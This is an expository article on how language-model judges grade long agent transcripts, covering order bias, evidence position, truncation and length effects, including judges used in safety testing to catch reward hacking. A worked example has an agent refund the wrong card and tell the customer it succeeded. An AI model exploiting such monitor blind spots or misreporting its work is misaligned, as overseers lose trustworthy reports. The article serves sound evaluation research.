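# Position effects, order sensitivity and weak hypothesis revision in language-model judges of long transcripts

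## How a language model judges a long transcript

An LLM judge is a large language model used to grade, compare or classify the output or behaviour of another system. That system may be a chatbot, but increasingly it is an agent, which is a model that runs in a loop, calls tools such as a browser or a payments system, and decides what to do next. The judge works from the transcript, the ordered record of messages, tool calls and tool results. Researchers also call this a trajectory or a log.

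*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of using language models as judges, which then mostly read short chat answers. Human raters were slow and expensive, and no simple program could score an open-ended answer, so the study tested whether a strong model could replace the raters. Unlike older automatic metrics, a model also produces an explanation of its scores.

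Benchmarks for agents that operate a computer have usually checked each task with its own script, which might look at the address of the final page or a record in a database. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHorizon*, point out that such scripts are hard to write when a task has several valid outcomes. For example, a logo can satisfy the request without matching a reference image pixel for pixel. A language-model judge can assess each of these cases individually, as an experienced reviewer would.

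Developers also use judges' verdicts to train models. A developer can generate thousands of agent runs, keep the ones a judge passes and train the next model on them. A judge that errs during this filtering discards good examples or lets bad ones into the training set. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of filtering and a more direct use, in which the judge's score serves as the reward in reinforcement learning.

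Judge models are also used in safety testing. Anthropic has used a toolbox called Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, one model simulates scenarios for the model under test, and a judge model scores the resulting transcripts for misaligned behaviour. The evaluation organisation METR also runs judges over finished transcripts. METR's *Running Scout Scans* gives examples of what to look for, such as unsafe tool use and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend).

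### Why the transcripts are so long

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token is about 3.5 English characters for Claude, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. A model's context window is all the text it can refer to while it writes an answer, including the answer itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives the window's size as a million tokens for the company's current models and 200,000 for some others.

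An agent can use up much of a model's context window because each tool result is added to the transcript and normally stays there. *TrajLong* (2026), a paper on training models with agent runs, reports mean lengths of about 83,000 tokens for coding runs and 66,000 for search runs. *IdeaTrail* (2026) is a collection of 1,170 runs in which agents develop scientific ideas. Of these, 98.5% exceed 64,000 tokens, about 30% exceed 128,000, and the longest is 255,865. Those figures count the full stored record. Counting only the message text reduces the total by about a third, so a transcript's length depends partly on how it is recorded.

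Research agents produce much longer transcripts. Those in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) can exceed four million characters, which is over a million tokens by the rule of thumb above. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe a single run that generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work that the main agent had delegated to sub-agents. They attribute the growth to evaluators turning to open-ended tasks, because short, fixed tests no longer separate the best models. Evaluators also have to allow large token budgets, since an agent's measured performance can depend heavily on its budget, and the resulting transcripts are more than their human reviewers can read.

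### Kinds of judge

In pairwise judging, the model gets two candidates and says which is better or declares a tie. In pointwise judging, it gets one candidate and gives it a score or a label. Pairwise judging scales poorly because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Zheng and colleagues note that a pointwise judge may miss subtle differences between two answers, and that its scores may shift when the judge model changes. *BabelJudge* (2026) calls pairwise comparison the standard approach for agent runs. That seems too strong, since most of the tools and benchmarks described here grade one run at a time.

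Judges also differ in what they can do before they answer. A direct judge, as Lù and colleagues call it, receives a fixed representation of the transcript in one request. An agentic judge uses tools to choose what to read or check before it gives a verdict.

You et al. formally define a fixed-context judge as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing under evaluation, C is whatever comes with it (a rubric, a reference answer) and ŷ is the verdict. The judge can base its verdict only on x, C and what the model already knows. An agentic judge works in a loop. Its state s holds the case and the findings so far. The judge takes an action a, such as opening a file, gets back an observation o, and updates its state to s′ = u(s, a, o). When it stops, it computes ŷ = g(s) from the last state. This definition is a little wider than "a judge with tools", since it also includes panels of models that check one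 another's reasoning.

### Flattened single-pass judging

The simplest way to run a direct judge, called flattened single-pass judging, is to put the whole transcript into one prompt as plain text and take one verdict from one call.

Judging a long transcript starts with serialising the record, which means turning a structured log into one string of text. Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* describes how the standard judge does this in Inspect Scout, an open-source library for analysing transcripts. The judge numbers the messages, writes each one as a role followed by its text, and joins them together. By default it keeps the agent's reasoning and tool calls and drops system messages, the standing instructions from whoever deployed the agent. If a company keeps its refund rules in the system message, the judge doesn't receive them unless somebody adds them back.

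Some systems also impose a length limit at this stage. Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, allow 50,000 characters per run. Their program condenses bulky tool outputs and, where text repeats an earlier step, substitutes a short reference. If the result is still too long, it shortens the steps that show no sign of error before those that do. They do this because crude truncation can break the chain of causes that a diagnosis needs. But a customer's message that quietly changes the instructions is not an error, so it is among the first steps to be shortened.

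Next, the prompt combines the transcript with the rubric, the written criteria for the verdict. Scout's template first tells the model that it is an expert in transcript analysis, then gives the transcript between begin and end markers, followed by the question. The judge prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026) instead starts with the agent's instruction, followed by the transcript and then the guidelines for evaluating it. According to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), judges sometimes start performing the task in the transcript instead of grading it, and clear boundaries, such as Scout's markers, help to prevent that.

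The model then processes the prompt once and writes its answer. It usually writes a rationale that refers to particular messages, followed by a verdict that a program can extract, such as a last line reading "ANSWER: yes". Dubois and colleagues recommend this order because it makes the verdict easier to check and the stated reasoning more faithful, though they expect less benefit for models that already reason before answering. Because the rationale comes first, the model generates the verdict as a continuation of it, including any conclusion already stated there.

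Flattening the stored log into a prompt turns a tool result from a separate object, tied to the call that produced it and perhaps to a particular sub-agent, into a few lines among thousands. A model judging in a single pass can draw on the whole prompt as it writes, but it cannot call up a passage again when something looks suspicious, rerun a calculation or query the customer database. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* gives this as a reason for using an agentic judge, because some failures, such as a wrong unit or test data leaking into training, come to light only when the judge recomputes a number from the run's own code. Even when all the evidence is in the prompt, a model may use it unevenly, often best near the start and the end (the U-shaped accuracy curve).

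People give a judge the whole transcript in one call mostly because it is cheaper and simpler. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) switched to a single call in *OSWorld-Pro* after trying two other methods. Their judge had to label each step of a computer-use run against a list of subgoals. At first they asked about every step and every subgoal separately, which took about 500 calls for the first question alone on an average run of 55 steps and nine subgoals. Passing earlier answers forward cut this to one call per step, but each call then had to wait for the one before it. They noticed that the judge was largely reusing information from previous calls, so they put the entire run, including screenshots, into one request of about 145,000 tokens. Of the models they tried, only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family accepted requests of that size.

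Companies have another reason to avoid pipelines that make many model calls per run. They re-evaluate their agents whenever they change a prompt, a tool or a model, and Phan and colleagues argue that such pipelines are hard to afford across thousands of runs.

Besides cost, another argument for judging a transcript in a single pass is that some questions require the whole record. To take an example from Dubois and colleagues, a judge looking for an inconsistency across a conversation cannot find it in a fragment that contains only half of the contradiction. Agentic judges are also not always better, since tools help some models and make others worse. However, when a transcript exceeds the judge model's context window, software has to split it, as Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent* describes for Scout, and the judging is no longer single-pass.

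### One wrong refund, four faults

Suppose an agent handles a customer-support conversation that runs to 200 steps. At step 40 the customer asks for a refund to card B. The conversation moves on to a delivery address and a discount code. At step 130 the agent calls the refund tool with card A, and the tool returns a success message because the payment system processed the refund without error. At step 200 the agent tells the customer that the refund has gone through and closes the ticket.

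The right verdict is failure. To reach it, a judge has to connect step 130 with something the customer wrote ninety steps earlier and discount the cheerful ending. The same problem occurs in real runs. In a 115-step recording that Lù and colleagues describe, the instruction asks for a triangle in a logo, but the logo gets a pentagon instead. The recolouring and export then follow the instruction, so the run looks like a success unless the judge checks the shape.

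Suppose a judge gets the refund case wrong. At least four different faults could be responsible.

**Candidate-order bias** is a preference for a candidate because of the slot it occupies. It needs two candidates, so a pointwise judge cannot have it. If a second agent served the same customer and refunded card B, a pairwise judge should prefer that run whether it comes first or second in the prompt. To test this, the tester swaps the two runs and asks again. The flip rate is the share of cases in which an irrelevant change like this reverses the verdict. Identical prompts do not always produce identical answers, even at temperature 0, the setting that minimises randomness, so the tester should also repeat the unswapped prompt to get a baseline. The tester should also check whether the reversals favour one slot, since random reversals would not.

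An **evidence-position effect** is a change in the verdict when the same decisive passage is moved elsewhere in the input. The test uses a single run. The tester takes the refund to card A, with its success message, and moves it from step 130 to step 60 or step 190, without changing the wording or total length. The refund still comes between the customer's request and the closing message, so the agent's mistake is the same. A judge that catches the mistake at step 190 but misses it at step 130 shows the effect.

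**Evidence-order sensitivity** is a change in the judge's verdict when it reads the same pieces of evidence in a different order, and the difference in order should not matter. Suppose the agent also checks the customer's identity, the delivery status and the age of the order, and none of these checks depends on another. The judge should reach the same verdict whichever comes first. Shuffling the checks also changes their positions slightly, but unlike a position effect, an order effect can appear in an input so short that no position in it is hard to read. Putting the refund before the customer's request would not be a fair test, because the agent would then have issued the refund before hearing about card B and could not have ignored the request.

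**Weak hypothesis revision** is the failure to test or give up an early explanation when later evidence contradicts it. For the first hundred steps, the agent is polite, careful and quick. A judge might conclude from this that the agent is competent, and then read the refund at step 130 as a completed task. It might even mention card A in its rationale and still pass the run. Nobody can observe a judge forming a view during a single pass, so the evidence for this fault has to be indirect. One test is to replace the competent opening with a neutral one of the same length, keeping the refund at step 130. Another is to ask the judge which card the customer named and which card received the money. If it answers both correctly but still passes the run, a failure to find the evidence doesn't explain the verdict.

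These faults can occur together, and a tester can seldom tell from a single wrong verdict which of them caused it. If the judge passes the refund run, it may have read step 130 poorly because of where it lay in the prompt, failed to revise a good impression formed from the opening, or both. The swap test can also mix two effects. When the two 200-step runs are pasted one after the other, swapping them moves the refund to card A from step 130 of 400 to step 330. A judge with no preference for either slot could still change its verdict because the decisive passage has moved. To distinguish slot preference from the effect of moving the passage, a tester could repeat the swap with shortened versions of both runs, or with two runs of equal quality and no decisive passage in either.

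## Preferring a candidate because of where it is shown

Candidate-order bias is usually called "position bias", but researchers also use that term for a different problem, a model's trouble with evidence in the middle of a long prompt. Primacy is a preference for the first slot, and recency is a preference for the second.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues used the swap test to measure how often each judge's verdict stayed the same when the two answers switched places. Most of their judges favoured the first answer. Newer models have replaced those judges, but the test has hardly changed. It needs no human labels because reversing the order can't change which answer is better, so a judge that reverses its preference must be wrong at least once.

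### Counting the outcomes of a swap

A judge that may declare a tie can respond in four ways when the two candidates swap places, and researchers differ on which of these count as a flip. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) describe all four in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. They had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian. Four judges then compared all six pairs of summaries for each article in both orders, for a total of 1,200 pairs per judge.

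Suppose a hypothetical judge compares the same N = 1,200 pairs, each in both orders. It picks the same summary both times on C = 600 pairs. On B = 360 it picks the same slot both times, so the winner changes. On U = 120 it answers "Equal" in one order and names a winner in the other, and on T = 120 it answers "Equal" in both.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict reversal | B/N | 360/1,200 = 30% |
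| Total order disagreement | (B + U)/N | 480/1,200 = 40% |
| Winner coverage | C/N | 600/1,200 = 50% |
| Stable abstention | T/N | 120/1,200 = 10% |
| Order consistency | (C + T)/N | 720/1,200 = 60% |

Zarei and colleagues also calculate a tie-adjusted bias, B/(B + C), which excludes every pair containing an "Equal". Here it is 360/960, or 37.5%. A paper could therefore reasonably report this judge's flip rate as 30%, 37.5% or 40%. Winner coverage should appear alongside any of these figures, because a judge that always answers "Equal" is perfectly consistent but useless for choosing between candidates.

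None of the measures gives the direction of the bias. If 330 of the 360 reversals favour the first slot, the judge has a strong primacy bias, but if they split 180 to 180, it may have no slot preference. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a preference-fairness score, which runs from −1 for a judge that always picks the first slot to 1 for one that always picks the second. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) uses a simpler index, |P(A wins) − 0.5|, the distance between the first slot's share of wins and one half. When the judge can't declare ties, this equals half the difference between the primacy and recency rates. A low value doesn't mean that reversals are rare, since the index would be zero for the judge with the 180–180 split, which reverses on 360 pairs.

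### Bias or noise

Swapping the order of the candidates shows little about position bias unless the judge is also run repeatedly on identical prompts. A judge that ignores order should still change its choice as often after a swap as it does between identical runs.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured the baseline, which is how often a judge disagrees with itself when the order stays fixed. Four judges from Google and Anthropic compared ten models' answers with a fixed reference answer. The reference always came first, and each judge received each prompt ten times at temperature 0. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13% of comparisons and two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 4.9%. The highest rate for any judge was 9.7%. The disagreements cluster on close calls. On comparisons where Gemini's verdict varied at all, any two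 of its runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

A small swap test in the same paper, on 80 prompts, seems too weak to support Ayyagari's conclusion that position bias "is ruled out on this pair" of models. The same model won overall in both orders, but the test compared a full model with its "lite" version, and the overall winner can stay the same even when many individual verdicts reverse. The other evidence is that run-to-run noise was about the same in each order (2.86% and 2.89% for Haiku), which doesn't measure how many verdicts changed between the orders. Ayyagari acknowledges that a more closely matched pair might behave differently.

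In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models judged 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1, with the answers in random order on each trial. The mean flip rate of 13.6% therefore mixes chance reversals with order effects and is not a same-order baseline. At temperature 0 the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. GPT-4o-mini favoured answer A on 72% of questions, which Yagubyan interprets as a preference for the first slot. But Yagubyan acknowledges that the judge may have been favouring its own writing, because answer A came from GPT-4o-mini and answer B from GPT-4o.

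The two papers also define a flip differently. If a judge picks A in eight runs out of ten and B in two, Yagubyan counts the minority verdicts and gets 20%. Ayyagari counts the pairs of runs that disagree, 16 out of 45, and gets 36%. The second definition is the right baseline for a swap test because a swap test also compares two single verdicts.

Zarei and colleagues tested the same judges with swapped summaries and with identical repeated prompts. For 50 of the articles, they sent every prompt three times, with the summaries placed before the article. When it had to name a winner, GPT-4o-mini changed 1.6% of its verdicts between identical passes and reversed about 46% after a swap, so chance explains almost none of its reversals. GPT-OSS-120b changed 14.9% between identical passes and reversed 21% to 26% after a swap, so more than half of its apparent bias could be noise. In the full set,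 its reversals favored the first slot in 11.3% of pairs and the second in 12.3%, a nearly even split that noise would produce. With the article placed first, however, they favored the first slot in 19.3% of pairs and the second in 5.9%, which looks like bias.

A judge can be repeatable without being fair, since one that always picks the first slot will give the same answer every time. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges released up to April 2026. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of those they ran several times, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1. It also had the largest position bias of all 21, at 0.192 on their index. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest, at 0.002, but the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125. Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.083. Norman and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so these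 judges might behave differently in normal use.

### Do long candidates make it worse?

Agent transcripts are far longer than chat answers, so it would be useful to know whether length makes candidate-order bias worse. The results conflict.

Shi and colleagues collected over 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges on two benchmarks, MT-Bench and DevBench. They found that prompt length affected the bias only weakly, while the quality gap between the candidates affected it strongly. Judges were most likely to reverse their verdicts when the answers were about equally good.

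Both findings need qualifying. The answers in MT-Bench average only 194 tokens, so a weak effect of length there is little evidence about candidates hundreds of times longer. Shi and colleagues calculate the quality gap from the judges' own verdicts. For two candidates the gap is |w − ½|, where w is one candidate's win rate and every reversed pair counts as half a win for each side, so the gap is zero if every pair reverses and can reach its maximum only if none does. Some of the relationship between small gaps and reversals therefore follows from how the gap is calculated.

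*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by fixing the difficulty in advance. Its test suite, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, all six come from Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the order of the answers was swapped, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard ones. Across the 13 judges, the rate roughly tripled from easy to hard pairs. Different human annotators who saw the same pair in opposite orders disagreed on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones.

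SAGE's measure includes random flips, which are also more common when the candidates are close in quality, so the tripling isn't all bias. Feng and colleagues show that a judge's average score barely changes over ten runs, but an average over thousands of verdicts would be stable even if individual verdicts flipped at random. Whatever the cause, a single pairwise verdict is least reliable on the hard version, which resembles the common practice of using a judge to choose the best of several runs by the same agent for training.

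Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested judges on much longer texts, averaging over 9,000 tokens. They ran the swap test on the two pairwise parts of their benchmark, creative writing and medical reviews. On creative writing, GPT-4o-mini picked the same slot in both orders on 78.7% of pairs. Choosing at random would produce 50%, so noise cannot explain this rate. Kimi K2.6 did so on only 10.6% of the same pairs, so long candidates don't make every judge reverse its preference when the order is swapped.

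GPT-4o-mini is an old model, but its appearance in several of these papers allows a rough comparison.

| What GPT-4o-mini compared | Mean length of a candidate | Pairs on which a swap changed the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chat answers in MT-Bench (Norman and colleagues) | about 190 tokens | 12.7% |
| Answers with an objectively correct choice in JudgeBench (Norman and colleagues) | about 450 tokens | 38.0% |
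| News summaries, forced choice (Zarei and colleagues) | a tenth of the article | 28.0% or 45.9%, depending on layout |
| Medical reviews (Chen and colleagues) | about 4,800 tokens | 48.9% |
| Creative writing (Chen and colleagues) | about 3,500 tokens | 78.7% |

The prompts and tie rules differ from row to row, but length alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the short summaries in one layout produced about as many reversals as the medical reviews did. The difficulty of the comparisons fits the pattern at least as well. The summaries were all cut to the same length, so they differ less from one another, and judging creative writing is largely a matter of taste.

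Zarei and colleagues found that all four judges had reversal rates between 24% and 53% when they had to name a winner. They suggest that a judge picks by position when it can't tell which summary is better but has to choose. This is plausible, but their own check offers little support for it, because the pairs with reversed verdicts were barely more alike in wording than the other pairs (a cosine similarity of 0.876 against 0.868).

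The favoured slot also depended on the layout of the prompt. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, it was the slot next to the article. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 reversed towards the first summary on 52% of pairs and towards the second on 1%. With the article last, it reversed towards the first on 7% and towards the second on 26%. If judges treat agent runs the same way, moving the task description from the top of the prompt to the bottom could change which run a judge favours.

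To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to lengthen the same pairs without changing their quality, then compare reversals with a repeat baseline. None of these researchers did that or compared whole agent transcripts. Chen and colleagues sorted their texts by length but measured accuracy, which fell with length in three of six datasets and not in creative writing. Long candidates probably make the bias worse for some judges, mainly by making the better candidate harder to identify, but this is an inference.

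### Judging both orders

The standard remedy is to judge each pair of candidates in both orders and combine the results. A developer can average the two verdicts, or accept a winner only when both verdicts agree and otherwise record a tie.

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls, so comparing six candidates, which make 15 pairs, takes 30 calls instead of 15. This hardly matters for short answers, and Feng and colleagues put the price of 19,500 verdicts at under $7. But two coding runs of the average length reported in *TrajLong*, 83,000 tokens each, make a prompt of 166,000 tokens, which has to be sent again with the order swapped. When a prompt holds more than two candidates, Shi and colleagues rotate the list so that each candidate appears once in each position, which takes as many calls as there are candidates.

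If the preference for a slot is equally strong in both orders, averaging cancels it out of the overall win rate, but doesn't identify a winner for the pairs that reversed. Suppose that 400 of the invented judge's 600 consistent verdicts favour model X over model Y. X wins 67% of those verdicts. If the other 600 pairs count as ties, worth half a win each, X's win rate is (400 + 300)/1,200, or 58%. Both figures are legitimate, but a table of results should make clear which one it contains.

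Letting the judge itself declare ties does not reliably reduce order disagreement. When Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option to the plain question, total order disagreement rose in six of eight settings, often because judges answered "Equal" in one order and named a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose "Equal" for only one of 1,200 pairs with the article first, but its disagreement rose from 53.2% to 69.8%, so merely mentioning ties had changed how it chose between A and B.

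The better method combines the "Equal" option with a step called reflection. The judge first analyzes each summary separately, without naming a winner, and then uses both analyses to compare the summaries on four criteria. It reuses the same analyses for both orders, so part of its reasoning can't depend on the order. The method cut total disagreement by 44% to 65% in all eight settings.

That reduction is less impressive because it is measured against judging by criteria with neither change, which was already worse than the plain question in seven of eight settings. With the summaries first, GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rose from 45.9% on the plain question to 82.2% when it judged by criteria, then fell to 36.4% with both changes. Its winner coverage was 54.1% on the plain question and 8.9% with both changes. Across all settings, the combined method produced a consistent winner on only 9%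 to 29% of comparisons. Abstaining may be right when two summaries are equally fluent, but it doesn't help a developer who has to pick one.

It is unclear whether reasoning before the verdict generally reduces the bias. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120b became more consistent as they raised its reasoning effort, but Chen and colleagues found that turning on Qwen3-32B's thinking mode raised swap inconsistency from 16.0% to 21.3% on creative writing and from 21.1% to 37.8% on medical reviews. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measures how much a model's judgments differ between the two orders. Leaving out the written reasoning always lowered the mean squared difference, even where it raised the mean absolute difference. Squaring gives large differences more weight, so this means fewer extreme shifts.

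### Agreement between orders is not accuracy

If a judge changes its verdict when the candidates are swapped, one of the two verdicts is wrong, but a judge that gives the same verdict both times can still be wrong. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer text will pass every swap test. Before Zarei and colleagues equalised the lengths of their summaries, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, and swapping the order would not have removed that preference.

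The creative-writing results from Chen and colleagues show that a judge can be consistent across orders and still agree poorly with humans. Kimi K2.6 had the lowest inconsistency of any judge, 10.6%, but it matched the human preference only 55.9% of the time, averaged over both orders. GPT-4o-mini matched it 51.1% of the time, with an inconsistency of 78.7%. If a judge reverses its verdict when the order changes, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so the pair counts as half correct. Assuming no ties, Kimi was therefore right on (0.559 − 0.053)/0.894, or about 57%, of the pairs it judged consistently. The same calculation gives about 55% for GPT-4o-mini, so keeping only the consistent verdicts would have left both judges not much better than chance.

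In a similar case, Norman and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini had a position bias of only 0.013, among the smallest they measured, but the lowest agreement with human raters on MT-Bench of all 21 judges. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.376, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### When to repeat

Repeating a prompt with the candidates in the same order reduces noise, but if position biases the verdict, the repeats only make it look more certain. Swapping the candidates exposes this bias, so any extra calls should be split equally between the two orders.

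Most pairs need few repeated trials. In Yagubyan's data, one verdict matched the majority of 50 trials 86.6% of the time. Three trials brought this to about 90% and eleven to 95%. But on the 15 least stable questions, it took 15 trials to reach 90%, and 50 were not enough for 95%. Yagubyan therefore recommends screening everything with five to ten trials and running 20 to 50 on the ambiguous cases. For long transcripts, the number of calls could be reduced by making one in each order and adding more only where the two verdicts disagree. Predicting likely flips from the model's internal activations might also save some of those calls. But Yagubyan's figures measure agreement with the judge's own majority verdict, so repetition can make a judge more consistent without making it more accurate.

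### One transcript has no slots

Swapping the order of candidates doesn't help a judge that reads a single transcript, because there is only one candidate. The nearest equivalent is averaging the judge's scores over different orders of the evidence, when the order shouldn't matter.

A developer comparing two runs can avoid slots by scoring each run alone, but this is less precise. Yagubyan estimates that a single score on a ten-point scale has a margin of error of ±1.2 points, while the average gap between the answers in that study was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Separate scores also often differ from pairwise verdicts. Even for the most consistent judge Feng and colleagues tested, the two matched on only 78% of easy pairs and 42% of hard ones.

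A judge that prefers the same candidate when the order is swapped may still be unreliable on a single long transcript. For example, it could miss a refund to card A at step 130.

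## Where the decisive evidence sits in the transcript

A judge that catches the refund to card A when it appears at step 190 but misses it at step 130 shows an evidence-position effect. To measure the effect, a tester moves the decisive passage and keeps the judge's question and the surrounding text (the filler) unchanged.

Let A(p, L) be the share of correct verdicts when the passage is a fraction p of the way through a transcript of L tokens. The evidence-position effect between two places is A(p₁, L) − A(p₂, L). Measuring this effect takes many transcripts because a single verdict can change by chance. With 50 transcripts at each place, an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

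A judge may miss a passage deep in a long transcript because of the passage's position, but two other causes can produce much the same error.

| Cause | What happens to accuracy | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation: the model never received the passage | It falls to the level of guessing once the passage lies beyond the cut | Raise the limit and see whether the drop moves |
| Length: the input is too long for the model to use well | It falls as the transcript grows, even with the passage in a good place | Add filler but keep the passage next to the question |
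| Position: some places are worse than others | It varies between places in a transcript of one length | Move the passage and change nothing else |

Length and position are hard to separate completely. A passage halfway through a transcript is 4,000 tokens from the end if the transcript has 8,000 tokens, and 32,000 from the end if it has 64,000. Adding text while keeping p fixed therefore also moves the passage further from a question at the end of the prompt.

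### Lost in the middle

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the position effect its usual name. It showed that models answering questions from a set of documents used relevant information less well when it was in the middle of the input than at the beginning or end. In the same year, Greg Kamradt tested whether models could retrieve a fact placed at different depths in a long text, a test known as "needle in a haystack". Tests of this kind became standard for retrieval.

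Models from 2026 are also less accurate when the evidence is in the middle of the context. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on BABILong, which hides simple facts in long stretches of unrelated text. Two, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, are ordinary generative models. The third, Jev, is a decision model, which returns probabilities over a fixed list of answers in one pass and writes no text. The contexts were 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens long, and the researchers grouped the questions by which fifth of the context held the supporting sentence. All three models did worst when that sentence was near the middle, where Jev's accuracy dropped to 80.4%, so choosing from a fixed list of answers evidently doesn't prevent the dip.

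However, Duan and colleagues located the supporting sentences but did not move them, as a true position sweep would, so each fifth contains different questions. If the questions in the middle group happened to be harder, all three models would show the same dip.

### When the passage never reaches the model

Truncation is the easiest of the three causes to understand and to overlook. Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, studied it in Laya, a small public model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text in one pass. By default, Laya accepts up to 512 tokens, including the question and the options. If the text doesn't fit, the software drops the end of it.

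Khan and T took 177 short texts with known labels, such as reports of hardware faults, and placed each one at various points in 1,800 tokens of office boilerplate. A version of Laya that they had trained on long documents got 75.1% right when the decisive text began at token 400, but only 27.7%, about the rate expected from guessing, when it began at token 500. Raising the input limit moved the drop further along, as expected if the input was being truncated. The drop was spread over about the length of the passage. Accuracy was 48% when 40% of the passage fell inside the limit and 76% when all of it did.

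The model's confidence barely helped to detect missing evidence, because the model calculates it from the shortened text. Confidence averaged 0.82 when the decisive text was missing and 0.87 when it was there. A filter that accepted only answers with at least 90% confidence let through 59% of the requests with missing evidence, and 65% of those answers were wrong. A judge that receives a shortened transcript could be just as confident that the run was clean.

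Laya also had a position effect when none of the text was cut. In documents of only 600 tokens, the released version scored 57.6% with the evidence at the start, 35.0% in the middle and 41.8% at the end. The difference between middle and end is within the noise, but a version trained on short texts had a clearer U shape, scoring 68%, 36% and 60% at the same positions.

Adding text before the evidence lowered scores more than adding text after it. With the evidence at the end and a limit of 2,048 tokens, the score of the version trained on long documents fell from 83% to 72% as the document grew from 400 to 1,200 tokens. With the evidence near the start, its score stayed between 66% and 69%.

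These figures come from one small model classifying synthetic text, so they are a poor guide to how much a large judge would lose. But the step would appear in any system that cuts its input without regard to content. Phan and colleagues set a 50,000-character limit for production runs, which is much larger than Laya's. A 200-step conversation with bulky tool results can still exceed it, though their program selects what to shorten.

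### Length can hurt even when the model finds the evidence

A judge may do worse on a long transcript than on a short one even if it receives the whole transcript and can find the decisive evidence. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) lengthened short problems in maths, coding and general knowledge by inserting essays between the information needed and the question. They separately asked the model to copy out the information and the question word for word. Llama-3.1-8B copied both perfectly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems stretched to 30,000 tokens, as well as it did on the short versions, but its accuracy in solving the problems fell by 24.2%.

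Du and colleagues then removed the other possible explanations one at a time:

- They replaced the essays with blank spaces, so that there was almost nothing to distract the model. Llama and Mistral, the two small open models in the study, still lost at least 7 points on every task at 30,000 spaces.
- They put all the spaces first, with the information directly before the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral.
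- They put the filler back in the gap but masked it, so that the models could not attend to it at all. Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list fell from 97% to 47% at 30,000 masked tokens.

This complicates the test for weak hypothesis revision that asks the judge about the two cards. If the judge names both correctly but still marks the run as a pass, Du and colleagues' results suggest that length alone might be responsible. The tester could cut the neutral steps, keep the competent opening and ask for the verdict again. If the judge now marks the run as a fail, length is a more likely cause than weak hypothesis revision.

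The penalty was mostly smaller for large models. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on maths, 1 on general knowledge and none on addition, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on maths. These models are old now, and the inputs were short compared with agent transcripts, so it is hard to predict how a current judge would do at 200,000 tokens.

Du and colleagues shortened the input by having Mistral recite the relevant information and then answer from the recitation alone, which raised its maths score from 35.5% to 66.7% on inputs with 26,250 tokens of filler. This works only if the model can identify what is relevant. A judge asked whether the agent did its job might leave the card out of its recitation, because the question doesn't mention cards.

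Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, varied length and position together. The study scores a model on the same questions with no evidence, with the evidence alone and with the evidence inside a long text. The share of the evidence's benefit that survives in the long text is

R = (S_long − S_none) / (S_alone − S_none).

For example, a model that scores 10% without the evidence, 90% with the evidence alone and 50% with the long text has an R of 0.5. Xia generated 3,200 synthetic questions across four lengths and ten positions, and averaged R over the positions. The last row of the table, which is not from Xia, gives the share of prompts in which the evidence would have been visible if only 4,800 tokens of each prompt had reached the model.

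| | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.999 | 0.599 | 0.301 | 0.163 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.980 | 0.618 | 0.300 | 0.150 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.791 | 0.543 | 0.307 | 0.157 |
| Expected from a cut at 4,800 tokens | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

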